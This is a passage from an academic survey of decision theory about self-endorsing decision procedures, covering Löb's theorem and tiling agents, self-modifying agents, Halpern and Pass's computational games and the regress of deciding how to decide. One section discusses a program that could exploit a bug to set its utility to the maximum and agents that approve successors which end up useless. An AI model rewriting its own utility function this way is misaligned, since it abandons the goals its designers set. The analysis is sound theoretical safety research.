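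Meacham accepts a weaker principle, that a theory is not at fault for a bad result if no theory could avoid it without binding. But some theories can avoid these results. Under one, which he calls *committal decision theory*, the agent should work out which overall strategy looked best by her initial beliefs and values, and then follow it, even if she never committed to it earlier. This resembles choosing an optimal policy and has similar drawbacks. Under the evidential version, the agent should take one box even when both boxes are transparent. An alcoholic who likes the atmosphere of a bar should also go there, since the best strategy is to go and not drink, even if she knows that she will probably drink once she arrives.

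### Programs that have to prove their own reliability

Before trusting a program, an agent might want a proof that it will act well, and not just a favourable expectation. Suppose she acts only if she can prove in a formal system, T, that her act is safe, and she is deciding whether to hand over to a successor that follows the same rule using T. She can prove that the successor acts only when T proves the act safe. To conclude that its acts will be safe, she also has to prove that any act T proves safe is in fact safe.

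Löb's theorem, which also explains how two FairBots can cooperate, prevents this. It implies that T can prove "if T proves P, then P" only if T can already prove P. The agent can therefore confirm that T is reliable about a particular act only if she can prove that the act is safe without relying on the successor. If she has to do this for everything the successor might do, she gains little from having a successor.

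A consistent system cannot prove this principle for every statement. When P is "0 = 1", the principle becomes "if T proves 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". T can prove that 0 does not equal 1, so if it could also prove this instance, it could prove that it never proves 0 = 1, and therefore that it is consistent. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof for any consistent formal system of the usual kind that includes basic arithmetic.

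An agent could still trust a successor with a weaker proof system, because a stronger system can sometimes prove that a weaker one is reliable. But that successor would have to give its own successor a still weaker system, and so on. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff described this obstacle to self-modifying agents in 2013. It rules out only a general proof, from inside a system, that the system is reliable. A successor with the same system may still be reliable, and someone with a stronger system may be able to prove that it is.

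Stuart Armstrong pointed out in the same year that it also doesn't block an agent who decides by expected utility rather than proof. Demski and colleagues build on his observation. They say that a set of properties *tiles*, like a pattern repeating across a floor, if an agent who has them is not motivated to change them. They look for conditions under which an agent would leave her later decisions alone even if she could alter them.

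*Updateless decision theory*, which Wei Dai proposed in 2009, tells an agent to do what she would have wanted to commit to before she learned anything about her situation. Suppose a perfect predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks her for $10. If it lands tails, he gives her $100, but only if she would have paid after heads. Before the toss, a policy of paying is worth (0.5 × 100) − (0.5 × 10) = $45, and a policy of refusing is worth nothing. Once the coin has landed heads, causal and evidential theorists both refuse, but the updateless agent pays.

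If this agent chooses a whole policy at once, Demski and colleagues have a simple proof that she never strictly prefers to modify herself. They assume that the environment responds only to her outward behaviour. For any policy that includes rewriting herself, another policy produces the same behaviour without the rewriting and is worth just as much. They find this result unsatisfying, because an agent who has settled everything in one calculation has no later decisions to trust.

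An agent who instead makes each choice separately may fail to coordinate with herself. Suppose she presses a red or a green button, forgets doing so, and then chooses again, knowing that it is her second try. She gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing otherwise. If she expects to press red the other time, she does better by pressing red now, so she can end up with $5 instead of $10. Such an agent would have a reason to rewrite herself. Demski and colleagues first prove that she won't want to if problems like this never arise, but they admit that this assumes most of what they wanted to explain.

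Demski and colleagues' last theorem allows the agent to be uncertain about what she will do later, as long as she knows which rule she will use to decide. But it assumes that each modification applies to only one later choice, and that she can estimate the value of that choice as accurately as if she knew what it would be. They compare this to a chess player who knows how good her next move will be before she has found it. They present their theorems as preliminary sketches, and there is still no realistic account of how an agent can trust calculations she has not yet done.

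### Agents that can rewrite themselves

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies agents without these limits on calculation. At every step, the agent chooses both an action and the policy or utility function it will use next. In one example, a program rewarded for winning at chess discovers a bug that would let it replace its utility function with one that always returns the maximum. It should use the bug if it judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, but not if it judges the future by its present one, because after the change it would have no reason to play well.

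Everitt and colleagues conclude that the option to self-modify is harmless if and only if the agent predicts how a modification will change its later behaviour and judges the results by its current utility function. Every optimal policy for such an agent leaves its behaviour essentially unchanged, though the agent might still rewrite its code to run faster.

This result requires the agent to choose perfectly. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, show that an agent that falls slightly short may accept a successor that does much worse later. Their agent gets a utility between 0 and 1 at each step, and utility at step *t* is discounted by a factor of γ^(*t*−1), where γ is between 0 and 1. Measured at the start, the agent's choices are at most ε worse than the best ones. A loss of δ at step *t* counts for only γ^(*t*−1)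 × δ at the start, so the agent may accept a successor that will lose as much as ε/γ^(*t*−1) from that step onwards, up to the total utility available, 1/(1 − γ).

If γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.01, for example, the total available is 10, and the worst possible losses grow as follows.

| Step | Largest expected loss from that step on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 |
| 23 | 0.10 |
| 45 | 1.03 |
| 67 | 10 |

By step 67 the agent could have turned itself into one that achieves nothing. An agent that made errors of the same size but could not modify itself would lose at most 0.01 from any step onwards. If ε is 0, the loss is 0 at every step, which is Everitt and colleagues' result.

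Self-modification does not, however, add to the worst possible loss when the agent chooses perfectly but is slightly wrong about the utility function, the environment or the proper rate of discounting. This is because such an agent never changes into one that looks worse by its nearly correct beliefs. An error of 0.01 in the utility function causes a loss of at most 0.2 when γ is 0.9, however long the agent runs.

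These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues do not claim that a typical agent would do so badly. They assume that the agent can make any modification at any time and that nobody corrects it. The loss matters only to someone who cares about the distant future more than the agent does, since the agent at the start values it at no more than ε. But designers may make an agent discount the future only because long-term planning is hard to compute. They could then get an agent that approves of each successor, to within a tiny error, and ends up useless for their purposes.

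### Mistaken theories that endorse themselves

A theory may also endorse itself because of the mistake that makes it unreliable. An inconsistent formal system of the usual kind proves every statement, including the statement that everything it proves is true. Löb's theorem shows that a consistent system of this kind cannot prove that statement about itself.

The same can happen with ordinary beliefs. Suppose a man believes that a god revealed all his beliefs to him, including this one. If he asks whether his beliefs came from a trustworthy source, he can conclude from them that they did, without contradicting himself. His optimistic brother comes to believe that he is optimistic only because he inherited a gene that makes people expect good things whatever the facts are. The brother now has a reason to distrust his optimism, because he no longer thinks it reflects the evidence. The first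 man has no such reason, even if no god revealed anything to him.

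## What happens to self-endorsement when running or randomising a program costs something?

A program can output the best act every time and still not be worth running, because the computing needed to find that act may lower utility by more than the act raises it. In *Algorithmic Rationality*, Halpern and Pass (2014) extend game theory to account for this. In their *machine games*, each player picks a Turing machine, a standard mathematical model of a computer program, and the machine's output determines the act. The player's utility depends on both the outcome and how much computing the machine did.

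Each machine receives an input containing the player's private information, may draw on a supply of random bits, and computes an act. A complexity function then assigns a number to the machine's work on that input with those bits. The number might measure running time, memory or program length, and it can include the effort of replacing a program the player already has. A player may also care about the complexity of the other machines, as a quiz contestant does when the fastest to the buzzer gets to answer. In a Nash equilibrium of such a game, no player expects to do better by changing only her own machine. Players compare machines before they know their inputs. Halpern and Pass assume that players already know the complexity of every machine, and that finding the best one takes no effort.

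### Paying to compute

In one of their games, a single player receives a large odd number and can either say whether it is prime or decline to answer. She gets $2 for a right answer, loses $1,000 for a wrong one, and gets $1 for declining. If computing is free, she should run a program that tests the number, however long it is. If the test costs c dollars, running it earns her 2 − c dollars, so she should decline whenever c is more than 1. Guessing is better than declining only if she is right more than 99.9% of the time. About one in 35 odd numbers with around 100 binary digits is prime, so a program that always answered "composite" would be right 97% of the time but lose about $27 on average.

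Halpern and Pass also give a version in which a program that prints a fixed answer keeps its full payoff, while any program slow enough to test the number loses 2. Testing then earns 0, and the best program always declines. But a program that always prints "prime" earns 2 when the number is prime, and one that always prints "composite" earns 2 when it is composite. The best program overall is therefore not the best one for any particular input. This cannot happen in an ordinary game, because a player could improve her strategy by changing only what it does on the inputs where it performs badly. Here, a program that gave the right answer for each number would have to test the number, and so would lose 2.

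Whether the declining program endorses itself depends on what we assume the agent knows. An agent with perfect mathematical knowledge would be certain of the right answer as soon as she saw the number, and would wish her program had given it. For a player without that knowledge, Halpern and Pass suggest treating "the number is prime" and "the number is composite" as two states and giving each a probability. If she gives "prime" a probability of 1/35, declining is best by her probabilities, since it is worth 1, while answering "composite" is worth about −27 and answering "prime" about −971. The program is therefore self-ratifying only for an agent who hasn't done the computation it avoids.

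Information obtained during a run may also show that the rest of the run isn't worth carrying out. Halpern and Pass (2019), in *Sequential Equilibrium in Computational Games*, ask when a player would want to switch machines partway through. A guessing game from their earlier paper can illustrate this. A hidden bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the agent gets a payoff of 1 for guessing it correctly. She can first read signals, each more likely than not to match the bit, but every signal she reads reduces her payoff.

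Suppose a correct guess is worth 1, each signal is right 70% of the time, and reading a signal subtracts 0.03. A program that reads three signals and follows the majority guesses correctly 78.4% of the time, so it is worth 0.784 − 0.09 = 0.694. No other fixed number of signals is worth more. But if the first two signals agree, the third can't change the majority, so reading it loses 0.03 without improving the guess. A better program keeps reading until one answer is two signals ahead. It reads about 3.4 signals on average, guesses correctly 84.5% of the time and is worth about 0.741.

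Halpern and Pass compare a player who commits herself to a program in advance with one who can reconsider at each stage of the computation. The second player can use only the information her machine has stored, and discarding information may be sensible if memory is costly. They show that the two approaches lead to the same equilibria under natural assumptions about costs. They also think the cost of absorbing information helps explain why many people ignore new evidence once they feel confident enough.

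### Paying to randomise

Randomising can also be costly. People find it hard to be unpredictable, and a computer needs a source of random bits. In rock-paper-scissors, a player gets 1 for winning, −1 for losing and 0 for a draw. Without costs, the only equilibrium is for both players to show each sign with probability 1/3. Halpern and Pass suppose that a deterministic program costs 1 to run and a randomising program costs 2. If both players randomise evenly, each expects 0 − 2 = −2. A player who switched to always showing rock would still win, lose and draw equally often, but would expect 0 − 1 = −1.

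The same argument applies to every randomising program. Before costs, its expected payoff is an average of what the signs it uses would earn against the other player. At least one of those signs earns at least as much as the average, and a program that always shows that sign costs 1 less. So neither player randomises in equilibrium. But two deterministic programs are not in equilibrium either. If both show rock, each gets −1 and could get 0 by switching to paper. If one shows paper and the other rock, the rock player gets −2 and could get 0 by switching to scissors. The game therefore has no equilibrium.

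The sign that beats the other player's most likely sign is not always the better reply, although Halpern and Pass describe it that way. If the other player shows rock 40% of the time, scissors 39% and paper 21%, paper earns only 0.01 on average, while rock earns 0.18. This does not affect the proof, which needs only some sign that does as well as the mixture.

Any penalty for randomising, however small, removes the equilibrium. But if the penalty is ε, a player gains only ε by abandoning the even mixture. The two even mixtures therefore still form an ε-equilibrium, meaning that no player can gain more than ε by switching strategies. A player who finds it troublesome to change programs might reasonably keep randomising.

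An equilibrium can fail to exist even if random bits are free. Suppose a player of rock-paper-scissors uses a program whose first 10,000 steps cost nothing and whose later steps cost something, and her only source of randomness is a fair coin. A fixed number of tosses cannot produce a probability of exactly 1/3, because the number of equally likely sequences is a power of 2. She could toss the coin twice, show rock for two heads, paper for heads then tails and scissors for tails then heads, and start again after two tails. But she might have to start again any number of times. If she stops after 10,000 tails in a row and shows rock, she comes extremely close to an even mixture without reaching it.

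Halpern and Pass point out that championship rock-paper-scissors players clearly do not randomise evenly, and that a cost of randomising would explain this. This is weak evidence for such a cost, because a player who randomises evenly has no expected advantage over any opponent. A player who wants to win a tournament therefore has a reason to look for patterns in her opponents' play even if randomising is free.

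In these examples, a player can exploit a predictable opponent at no cost. If prediction is costly too, imperfect randomising can be stable. Halpern and Pass cite a 2001 study by Mark Walker and John Wooders, who found that professional tennis players switch between serving left and right too often for their serves to be random. Suppose the receiver gets 1 for each serve she predicts correctly, loses 1 for each wrong prediction and gets 0 if she doesn't predict. If the server's habits let her predict 51% of serves correctly, she could gain 2 over 100 serves. If the concentration she loses working out the pattern lowers her payoff by more than 2, she won't try, and then the server has no reason to put more effort into randomising.

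### When an equilibrium must exist

Halpern and Pass prove that an equilibrium exists if randomising is free, meaning that a mixture of programs costs no more than whichever program it selects, and a few other conditions hold. Players must choose from a finite set of deterministic programs or mixtures of them, there must be finitely many possible inputs, and a program must be able to calculate the payoffs and input probabilities to any desired accuracy. In rock-paper-scissors, a mixture of three programs that each cost 1 would also cost 1. Both players could then randomise evenly and expect a payoff of −1, and neither could do better by always showing the same sign.

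The proof treats each deterministic program as an act in an ordinary game, with the program's running cost already subtracted from its payoffs. Nash's theorem then guarantees an equilibrium in which the players may mix programs. A program must also be able to carry out the mixture, but some games have equilibria only at irrational probabilities. Halpern and Pass use a theorem of Alfred Tarski's to show that at least one equilibrium has probabilities that a program can calculate to any desired precision. The program assigns each act an interval between 0 and 1 whose length equals the act's probability. It then generates a random binary fraction one digit at a time until the digits determine which interval contains the fraction. It will almost certainly stop eventually, but there is no limit on how long this could take.

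The assumption that randomising uses no resources is easier to accept on Aumann's view that the probabilities in an equilibrium describe what players believe about each other. Each player may then run a deterministic program, so nobody needs to randomise. This view does not help an agent whose opponent can predict exactly what a deterministic program will do.

### A price on mixing for a single agent

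As Halpern notes, Reed Richter showed in 1984 that a ratifiable act may not exist if randomising has a cost. The Mean Demon can illustrate this, although Skyrms's version of the problem did not let the agent randomise. The agent loses 50 by choosing act 1, or 100 by choosing act 2, if the demon has foreseen her choice. When randomising has no cost, her only ratifiable option is to choose act 1 with probability 2/3.

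Now suppose that mixing carries a penalty of k. Given that the agent adopts the 2/3 mixture, each simple act has an expected value of −33.3, while the mixture has an expected value of −33.3 − k. For any k above zero, she would therefore do better to choose either act. Every other mixture is also unratifiable, because a simple act was already better than it without the penalty. Acts 1 and 2 are still unratifiable, so she has no ratifiable option.

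| Price of mixing, k | Mixture, if the demon foresees the mixture | Act 1, if he foresees the mixture | Act 1, if he foresees act 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −33.3 | −33.3 | −50 |
| 5 | −38.3 | −33.3 | −50 |
| 20 | −53.3 | −33.3 | −50 |

If the demon responds to the agent's whole program, the 2/3 mixture is still the optimal policy as long as the penalty for mixing, k, is below about 16.7. If k is 5, for example, an agent who always mixes loses 38.3 on average, compared with 50 if she always chooses act 1. But once the demon has responded to the mixture, she can avoid the penalty by choosing act 1.

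Spencer takes from Gallow a graded measure of ratifiability, which scores an option by how far it falls short of its best alternative. This measure gives a different cutoff. The mixture scores −k and act 1 scores −50, so the mixture ranks higher until k reaches 50. When k is 30, the mixture therefore ranks above act 1 even though it leaves the agent worse off on average.

Even a tiny penalty for randomising is enough to rule out a mixed strategy, because the mixture was no better than the acts it mixes. In *Weakly Self-Ratifying Strategies*, Gibbard calls such cases "neutral equilibria", in which each person's strategy is a best response to the other's but not the only one. He finds it strange that the standard theory counts a mixed strategy as rational when, by expected-utility reasoning, each act it might select and every other lottery among those acts must be rational too.

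A player has less reason to stop randomising when the random bits help with the calculation than when they hide a choice. In practice, randomised primality tests are much faster than deterministic ones. Suppose only a randomised test is fast enough to run for free in the prime-number game, and that it is wrong less than once in 1,000 runs. Running it is then worth more than declining, and may be strictly better than any other program the player could run.

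### Dicing with Death

In 2014 the philosopher Arif Ahmed argued against causal decision theory using a version of Death in Damascus in which a man can pay a small fee to let a coin decide where he goes. Death has predicted whether the man will buy the toss, but cannot predict how the coin will land. Lu's *On Dicing with Death* sets out the argument with survival worth 10 and death worth 0. Averaging over heads and tails gives the following values.

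| | Death in Aleppo | Death in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | 0 | 10 |
| Stay in Damascus | 10 | 0 |
| Pay for the toss | 5 − fee | 5 − fee |

The U of going and the U of staying add up to 10 whatever probability the man gives to Death's being in Damascus, so at least one of them is 5 or more. The toss is always worth less than 5, so causal decision theory never recommends it. Yet if Death's predictions are right 99% of the time, a man who simply picks a city has a 1% chance of survival, and the toss would raise this to 50%. Ahmed thinks a rational man has to buy the toss, and that causal decision theory must therefore be false.

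The toss isn't ratifiable either. Supposing the man buys it, going to either city is worth 5, while the toss is worth 5 minus the fee. Anyone who thinks he should buy it therefore has to reject ratifiability as a requirement, at least when no option is ratifiable.

Schwarz answers Ahmed in a post with the same title, *Dicing with death*. He argues that Ahmed ignored how the man's beliefs would change as he deliberated. As in the original problem, the man ends up undecided between the cities, and some process other than deliberation has to break the tie. The outcome then depends on whether Death can foresee how the tie will be broken. Schwarz compares the average results for agents who follow each theory.

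| What Death can foresee | Causal agent | Evidential agent |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 − fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 − fee |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

The causal agent does better in the first two cases because staying undecided lets her randomise without a penalty. But this comparison assumes that an evidential agent has to decide. If indecision were one of the evidential agent's options, it would have a V of 5 in those cases, and she could choose it too.

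In Ahmed's case, Death can foresee how indecision ends but not how the coin lands. Schwarz denies that causal decision theory tells the man to remain undecided here. As in the problem without a coin, neither city is a stable choice, and neither is indecision. Paying for the toss is not a stable choice either, because if the man is certain that he will pay, going straight to a city offers the same chance of survival without the fee.

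Schwarz finds this awkward but thinks it becomes more plausible the more the man must give up to use the coin. Suppose he would have to give up his arms. If he is confident that he will do so, he should also think that going straight to Aleppo would give him an even chance of living and let him keep his arms. Schwarz suggests that the toss seems obviously right because people assume that some option must be rational and see that neither city is. But he allows that one could rank the unstable options by how good each looks to someone who has settled on it. The toss then comes first, and Ahmed also recommends it.

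Lu replies that the man has no reason to buy the merchant's coin if he can randomise in his head, and that if the fee is a penny, he can flip that penny instead. The example therefore needs a Death who can foresee the result of every free method of randomising but not of the merchant's coin. Lu doubts that the man could reasonably believe in such a Death. Statistics about the man's past would be a poor guide to an encounter he has never had before. A simulation of his reasoning would show Death that the man ends up evenly undecided, but not which city he then goes to.

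This part of the reply is not convincing. The man's choice may look random to him but still depend on facts about his brain that Death can observe, while the merchant's coin could depend on a truly random physical process. Lu shows that the story needs such an explanation but doesn't rule one out.

Lu also compares two penalty kicks against a goalkeeper who saves 99% of the shots he faces. The player has a device that randomises the direction of her kick but leaves a small scar on her hand. In the first case, the goalkeeper watches her muscles until the last moment. The device prevents him from reading her movements, so causal decision theory recommends it. In the second, he chooses a side when she steps onto the pitch, then closes his eyes. Lu thinks that the device would now scar her without helping her score, and that Ahmed's readers confuse Death with the first goalkeeper.

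The comparison makes the causal theorist's view easier to understand, but it doesn't settle the dispute. If the second goalkeeper is as accurate as Lu supposes, players who use the device will score about half the time and players who don't about 1% of the time. An evidential theorist would use it in both cases. A causal theorist would gladly commit to using it before she stepped onto the pitch, but would then want to break the commitment. Lu accepts that causal theorists will do badly in Ahmed's problem, but blames the situation rather than the theory.

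### Paying for memory

Penalising memory can also change what a program will do. Ariel Rubinstein studied such penalties in 1986 using finite automata, which are machines that switch between a fixed number of internal states. Each player chooses an automaton for a repeated game, and her utility depends on its moves and its number of states.

Suppose two prisoners play the Prisoner's Dilemma repeatedly, with no fixed last round. Each has an automaton that stays silent until the other confesses and then confesses forever. If an automaton's act depends only on its current state, this program needs one state for silence and another for punishment. When both prisoners use it, neither ever confesses, so the punishment states are never reached. If each state reduces a prisoner's payoff even slightly, she does better to switch to a one-state automaton that always stays silent. The other prisoner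 then does better to confess every time, so cooperation breaks down. Two automata that always confess need only one state each, and they remain in equilibrium.

Halpern and Pass show that a penalty for using memory can have the opposite effect when the number of rounds is fixed. Without any such penalty, the only equilibrium is for both prisoners to confess in every round. In the last round, neither has anything to lose by confessing. Knowing this, neither has a reason to stay silent in the round before, and the same reasoning works back to the first round.

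*Tit for tat* is a program that stays silent in the first round and then copies the other player's previous move. In Halpern and Pass's version, the machine receives that move as an input, so it needs only one state and no memory. The best reply to tit for tat is to stay silent until the last round and then confess, but this requires counting the rounds. With Halpern and Pass's payoffs, confessing in the last round gains 2. With a discount factor of δ per round, that gain is worth 2δ^N in a game of N rounds. If δ is 0.9, this is about 0.70 in a game of ten rounds and about 0.01 in a game of fifty. If using memory to count lowers a player's utility by at least the discounted gain, counting isn't worthwhile.

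A program without memory might still confess at random, but it would probably do so before the last round, and tit for tat would then punish it. Halpern and Pass prove that if δ is between 0.5 and 1 and the game has more than two rounds, tit for tat is an equilibrium whenever memory costs at least 2δ^N. If memory has a cost for only one prisoner, she plays tit for tat and the other confesses only in the last round.

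Whether a charge for memory supports cooperation therefore depends on what counts as memory. Rubinstein charges for the state that carries out the punishment, while Halpern and Pass charge for the counter that would help a player escape it. In 1985, Abraham Neyman limited the size of the players' automata instead of charging for each state. Cooperation is possible under such limits, but the programs have to fill up each other's memory with a history of random moves, and Halpern and Pass think this makes them too complicated to explain how people behave.

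Halpern and Pass acknowledge a weakness in their explanation. A theorist can turn any strategy that a program can carry out into an equilibrium by assigning a high enough cost to every alternative. They answer that people keep using strategies they know are imperfect because changing them is a nuisance, and that experimenters can test claims about particular costs. For example, if people cooperate because they find it hard to keep track of the rounds, they should behave differently when a counter shows them how many are left.

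### Limits on computing time

A limit on running time can have the same effect as a charge, because time a program uses on one task is not available for another. *On the Non-Existence of Nash Equilibrium in Games with Resource-Bounded Players* (Halpern, Pass and Reichman, 2015) describes a game in which each program may take at most T steps. The programs first play matching pennies, then print as many characters as they can in their remaining steps. If one prints more than the other, its owner gets a bonus of 1.

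Generating a random bit uses at least one step. A player who randomises can therefore switch to a program with the best reply written into it, do at least as well in matching pennies, and use the saved step to print an extra character. If neither player randomises, one of them loses at matching pennies and would do better by showing the other side of the coin. So the game has no equilibrium, even if the players choose from a finite set of programs. Nash's theorem doesn't apply because it relies on a mixture of best replies being itself a best reply, and here mixing takes time. Halpern and colleagues show that the game doesn't even have an ε-equilibrium for any ε below 1, whereas rock-paper-scissors with a small charge for randomising comes close to having an equilibrium.

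They also study players who can take longer as the problem gets larger, but only within a *polynomial* limit. For a problem of size n, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n, such as n² or n¹⁰⁰. Each player may choose the power. Both receive the same list of puzzles, and whoever solves more wins a unit from the other.

The puzzles use one-way functions, which are easy to calculate but hard to reverse. Mathematicians widely believe that such functions exist but have not proved it. Solving puzzle i by trying every possible answer takes roughly nⁱ steps, so later puzzles are harder. If the functions are secure enough, a program limited to n² steps has almost no chance of solving more than 120 puzzles when n is large. But a player could replace it with a program that solves 121 by trying every answer, in about n¹²² steps. The new program is far slower but still within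 a polynomial limit. The other player could then do the same, so every program can be beaten by a slower one. Halpern and colleagues compare this to a game in which the player who names the largest number wins, and to the competition among Bitcoin miners for more powerful computers.

Removing the time limit restores the equilibrium, since both players can then solve every puzzle and draw. Making the puzzles hard enough can also restore it. If each game has only one puzzle, with an answer n digits long, no polynomial-time program has more than a negligible chance of solving it when n is large. Both players can then submit a program that guesses at random, and neither would gain more than a negligible amount by computing for longer.

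## What happens when choosing among programs costs something?

In Halpern and Pass's machine games, players lose utility for running a program but not for finding the best one. Halpern and Pass think this is reasonable for players with enough experience to know how every machine behaves. Other players have to learn this. In their conclusion, Halpern and Pass add that a player may also need to work out her probabilities or think up the alternatives, like a chess player looking for interesting lines of play. A theorist could subtract utility for this work too, but it would then be less clear what an optimal decision is, because the usual definition needs probabilities that the player may not yet have.

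Selecting a program can cost an agent something in two ways. First, she may have to compare programs to learn which is best, and this has a cost whether or not it changes her mind. Second, she may have to give something up to leave the program she already uses. This cost arises only if she switches, but it arises even if she already knows exactly what every program is worth.

### The cost of comparing programs

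Suppose an agent has a default program worth 10 and two rival programs, one worth 14 and the other worth 6, but she doesn't know which rival is which. A rival picked at random is worth 10 on average, so she has no reason yet to leave the default. She could also run a program that compares the rivals and then runs the better one.

| Cost of comparing | Compare, then run the best | Keep the default |
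|---|---|---|
| 3 | 11 | 10 |
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 5 | 9 | 10 |

Suppose the default program is worth 10 and a rival is worth 14. If comparing them costs 3, the comparing program is worth 11, so it is better than the default and passes its own test. If comparing costs 5, the comparing program is worth 9 and fails, because an agent who is about to run it would do better to keep the default. If she runs it anyway, she can't recover the 5, so she will endorse the rival even though she should not have looked for it.

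These figures assume that she knows what a comparison costs. Suppose it costs 3, but she first investigates whether it is worth making. Comparing brings her a net gain of only 1, so if the investigation costs more than 1, she ends up with less than the 10 she started with. She would have done better to compare the rivals without investigating first.

The investigation is worth even less by her own estimate. If she thinks a comparison is equally likely to cost 3 or 5, comparing is worth 10 on average, the same as the default. Learning the cost first would let her compare only when it is 3, which raises the average to (0.5 × 11) + (0.5 × 10) = 10.5, so learning the cost is worth 0.5 to her. Working out that value also takes effort, and she could ask whether that effort is worthwhile too.

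In *I Don't Want to Think About it Now*, Halpern and Pass (2011) apply their approach to a single decision-maker, who chooses the machine with the highest expected utility given her beliefs about how long each machine will run and how likely its output is to be right. A machine's cost can include the difficulty of finding it, since some algorithms are more obvious than others. Her beliefs can be false, even about mathematics. If she believes the comparison costs 5, she will keep her default and approve of doing so, even if the true cost is 3.

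The cost of comparing options may explain why people tend to stay with what they have. William Samuelson and Richard Zeckhauser found that when Harvard University offered its professors new health plans, older professors who already had a plan were much less likely to switch to a new one than new professors were to choose it. Suppose that three plans are worth 14, 12 and 6 to any professor, and that finding out which is best costs 3. A new professor who can't tell them apart gets about 10.7 on average by choosing at random and 11 (14 minus 3) by comparing, so it is sensible for her to compare. A professor who knows from experience that her own plan is worth 12 would also end up with 11 if she compared, so it is sensible for her to stay.

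Such a cost can also lead two agents to opposite conclusions when the same evidence is available to both. Suppose each agent stops reading once she is confident enough, and the early evidence slightly favours one conclusion while the later evidence strongly favours the other. An agent who already leaned towards the first conclusion becomes confident early and stops. An agent who leaned the other way keeps reading and becomes confident of the second. Neither then sees any reason to seek more evidence.

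Information can be valuable just because it makes a comparison easier. In another of Halpern and Pass's examples, a safe with a 40-digit binary combination holds a secret number. Learning the first 20 digits does not make any secret number more probable, so the standard calculation gives this information a value of zero. But it reduces the combinations to try from about a trillion to about a million. Similarly, a hint that reduced the cost of comparing the two rivals from 5 to 3 would be worth 1 to the agent, even if it gave her no evidence about which was better.

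### Deciding how to decide

In 1967 Savage considered someone who has to bet on a remote digit of π. Because the digit follows from what she already knows, expected utility theory requires her to calculate it, even if the calculation costs more than she could win. Savage asked whether the theory could allow for the cost of thinking without running into paradox.

Many economists still subtract the cost of thinking and let the agent choose whichever procedure is then best. The literature survey in *On the Complexity of Bayesian Signal Processing* (2026) lists Halpern and Pass among those whose agents weigh a better decision against the cost of reaching it. But it seems inconsistent to assume that an agent chooses her procedures perfectly if she chooses her acts imperfectly because thinking is costly. If she uses another procedure to choose among procedures, we have to explain how she chose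 that one, and so on forever.

Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015), in *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, describe a regress that arises when an agent accounts for the cost of evaluating policies. The agent maximises U(π) − C(π), where U(π) is the utility of a policy π and C(π) is the cost of evaluating it. Maximising this difference has a cost of its own, which C leaves out. Subtracting that cost gives a third quantity to maximise, with further costs. Each problem is also typically harder than the one before, so the agent's attempt to save effort adds to her work.

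Lipman (1991), in *How to Decide How to Decide How to*, argues that the regress does not make such models inconsistent. He imagines an agent who can take either $100 or a bet that pays $200 if a given 500-digit number is not prime and nothing if it is. As in the prime-number game, she doesn't know whether the number is prime. She can choose now or first try to test the number with a calculator. But she may not know whether the calculator can handle it, so she could also look for a book of algorithms or learn a programming language. Each way of reducing her uncertainty brings new uncertainty about how well it will work.

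Lipman asks whether there is a set of options at which this process stops. Such a set would include every way the agent has of reducing her uncertainty about the options in it. He builds it in levels. Level 0 contains the simple acts, level 1 adds procedures that investigate those acts before choosing one, level 2 adds procedures that investigate the level 1 procedures, and so on.

Going through all the finite levels is generally not enough. A procedure could carry out a computation introduced at level 1, then one introduced at level 2, and so on without limit. The agent could follow this procedure, but it doesn't belong to any finite level, so the model has to add it, along with her uncertainty about it, and then continue adding levels. Mathematicians use transfinite ordinals to continue a sequence past infinitely many steps, and Lipman proves that a long enough sequence of this kind always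 reaches a level at which there is nothing left to add.

The proof limits how many aspects of the agent's uncertainty a single computation can draw on, though the limit can be a very large infinite number. Without a limit, there would always be more computations than the model's states could describe, and the process would never stop. The finite levels are enough if each computation has finitely many possible results and draws on finitely many aspects of her uncertainty, and if there is a maximum number of steps.

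In Lipman's account, a theorist builds all these levels to describe everything the agent could do and how each option looks to her. Lipman does not suppose that the agent thinks through them all. He holds that once the description is complete, the theorist has to assume the agent takes the option that seems best to her, because nothing else would explain her choice.

This answers the charge of inconsistency, but it makes it easy for the agent to endorse her own procedure. The theorem applies even if her impressions are badly wrong. If she believes that comparing the two rivals costs 5, the default will look best to her at every level, unless some investigation that seems worth its cost would correct her. Lipman also does not explain how she recognises the option that looks best among such a vast set.

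Philippe Mongin and Bernard Walliser studied the regress in 1988. Lipman came across their work after finishing his own and describes their approach and conclusions as quite different from his. Thorstad (2022), in *Two Paradoxes of Bounded Rationality*, reports a result from a later paper by Mongin that a solution exists only if the agent's deliberation leads to the same act in every state of the world. In the example, such an agent would run the same program whichever one was better, so comparing the programs would be pointless.

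Thorstad objects to infinite hierarchies mainly because they have little to do with the problems people face. Each level takes more effort to think about than the last, and the benefits soon shrink. Someone deciding how much to save for retirement might wonder how to make the decision, and perhaps whether that is a good way to make it, but she will not go through many more levels.

### Stopping the regress early

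In 1983 the philosopher Jon Elster proposed that an agent should at some point stop deliberating and take a good enough option. Herbert Simon had called this *satisficing*. A satisficer might look for a hotel room under $150 within five miles of her conference and book the first one she finds. *Defeasible Decisions* (2013) similarly ends the regress by accepting that the highest level of reasoning may not be optimal. It also questions whether "optimal" means anything for an analysis that one could always extend.

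Thorstad objects that this does not show when to stop. Acting without further thought does not guarantee a satisfactory result, and a satisficer still has to set her standard and decide where to look first. The agent with the default program keeps it if she wants at least 10. If she wants at least 12, she has to look for a better program, and whether that is wise depends on how much she loses by comparing programs. She could also deliberate about the standard, but that restarts the regress.

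In *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs*, Ortega and Braun (2012) propose that the agent should be unable to reason about her limits at all. She searches at random until her resources run out, then takes the best option she has found. In one of their examples, she draws numbers from 1 to 10 and keeps the largest. Each further draw improves the expected result by less than the one before, and at a cost of 0.02 per draw, the best number of draws is 35. But an agent who calculated this would be reasoning about her own limits, which is what started the regress. On their account, only an outside observer describes her as balancing the benefits of searching against the costs.

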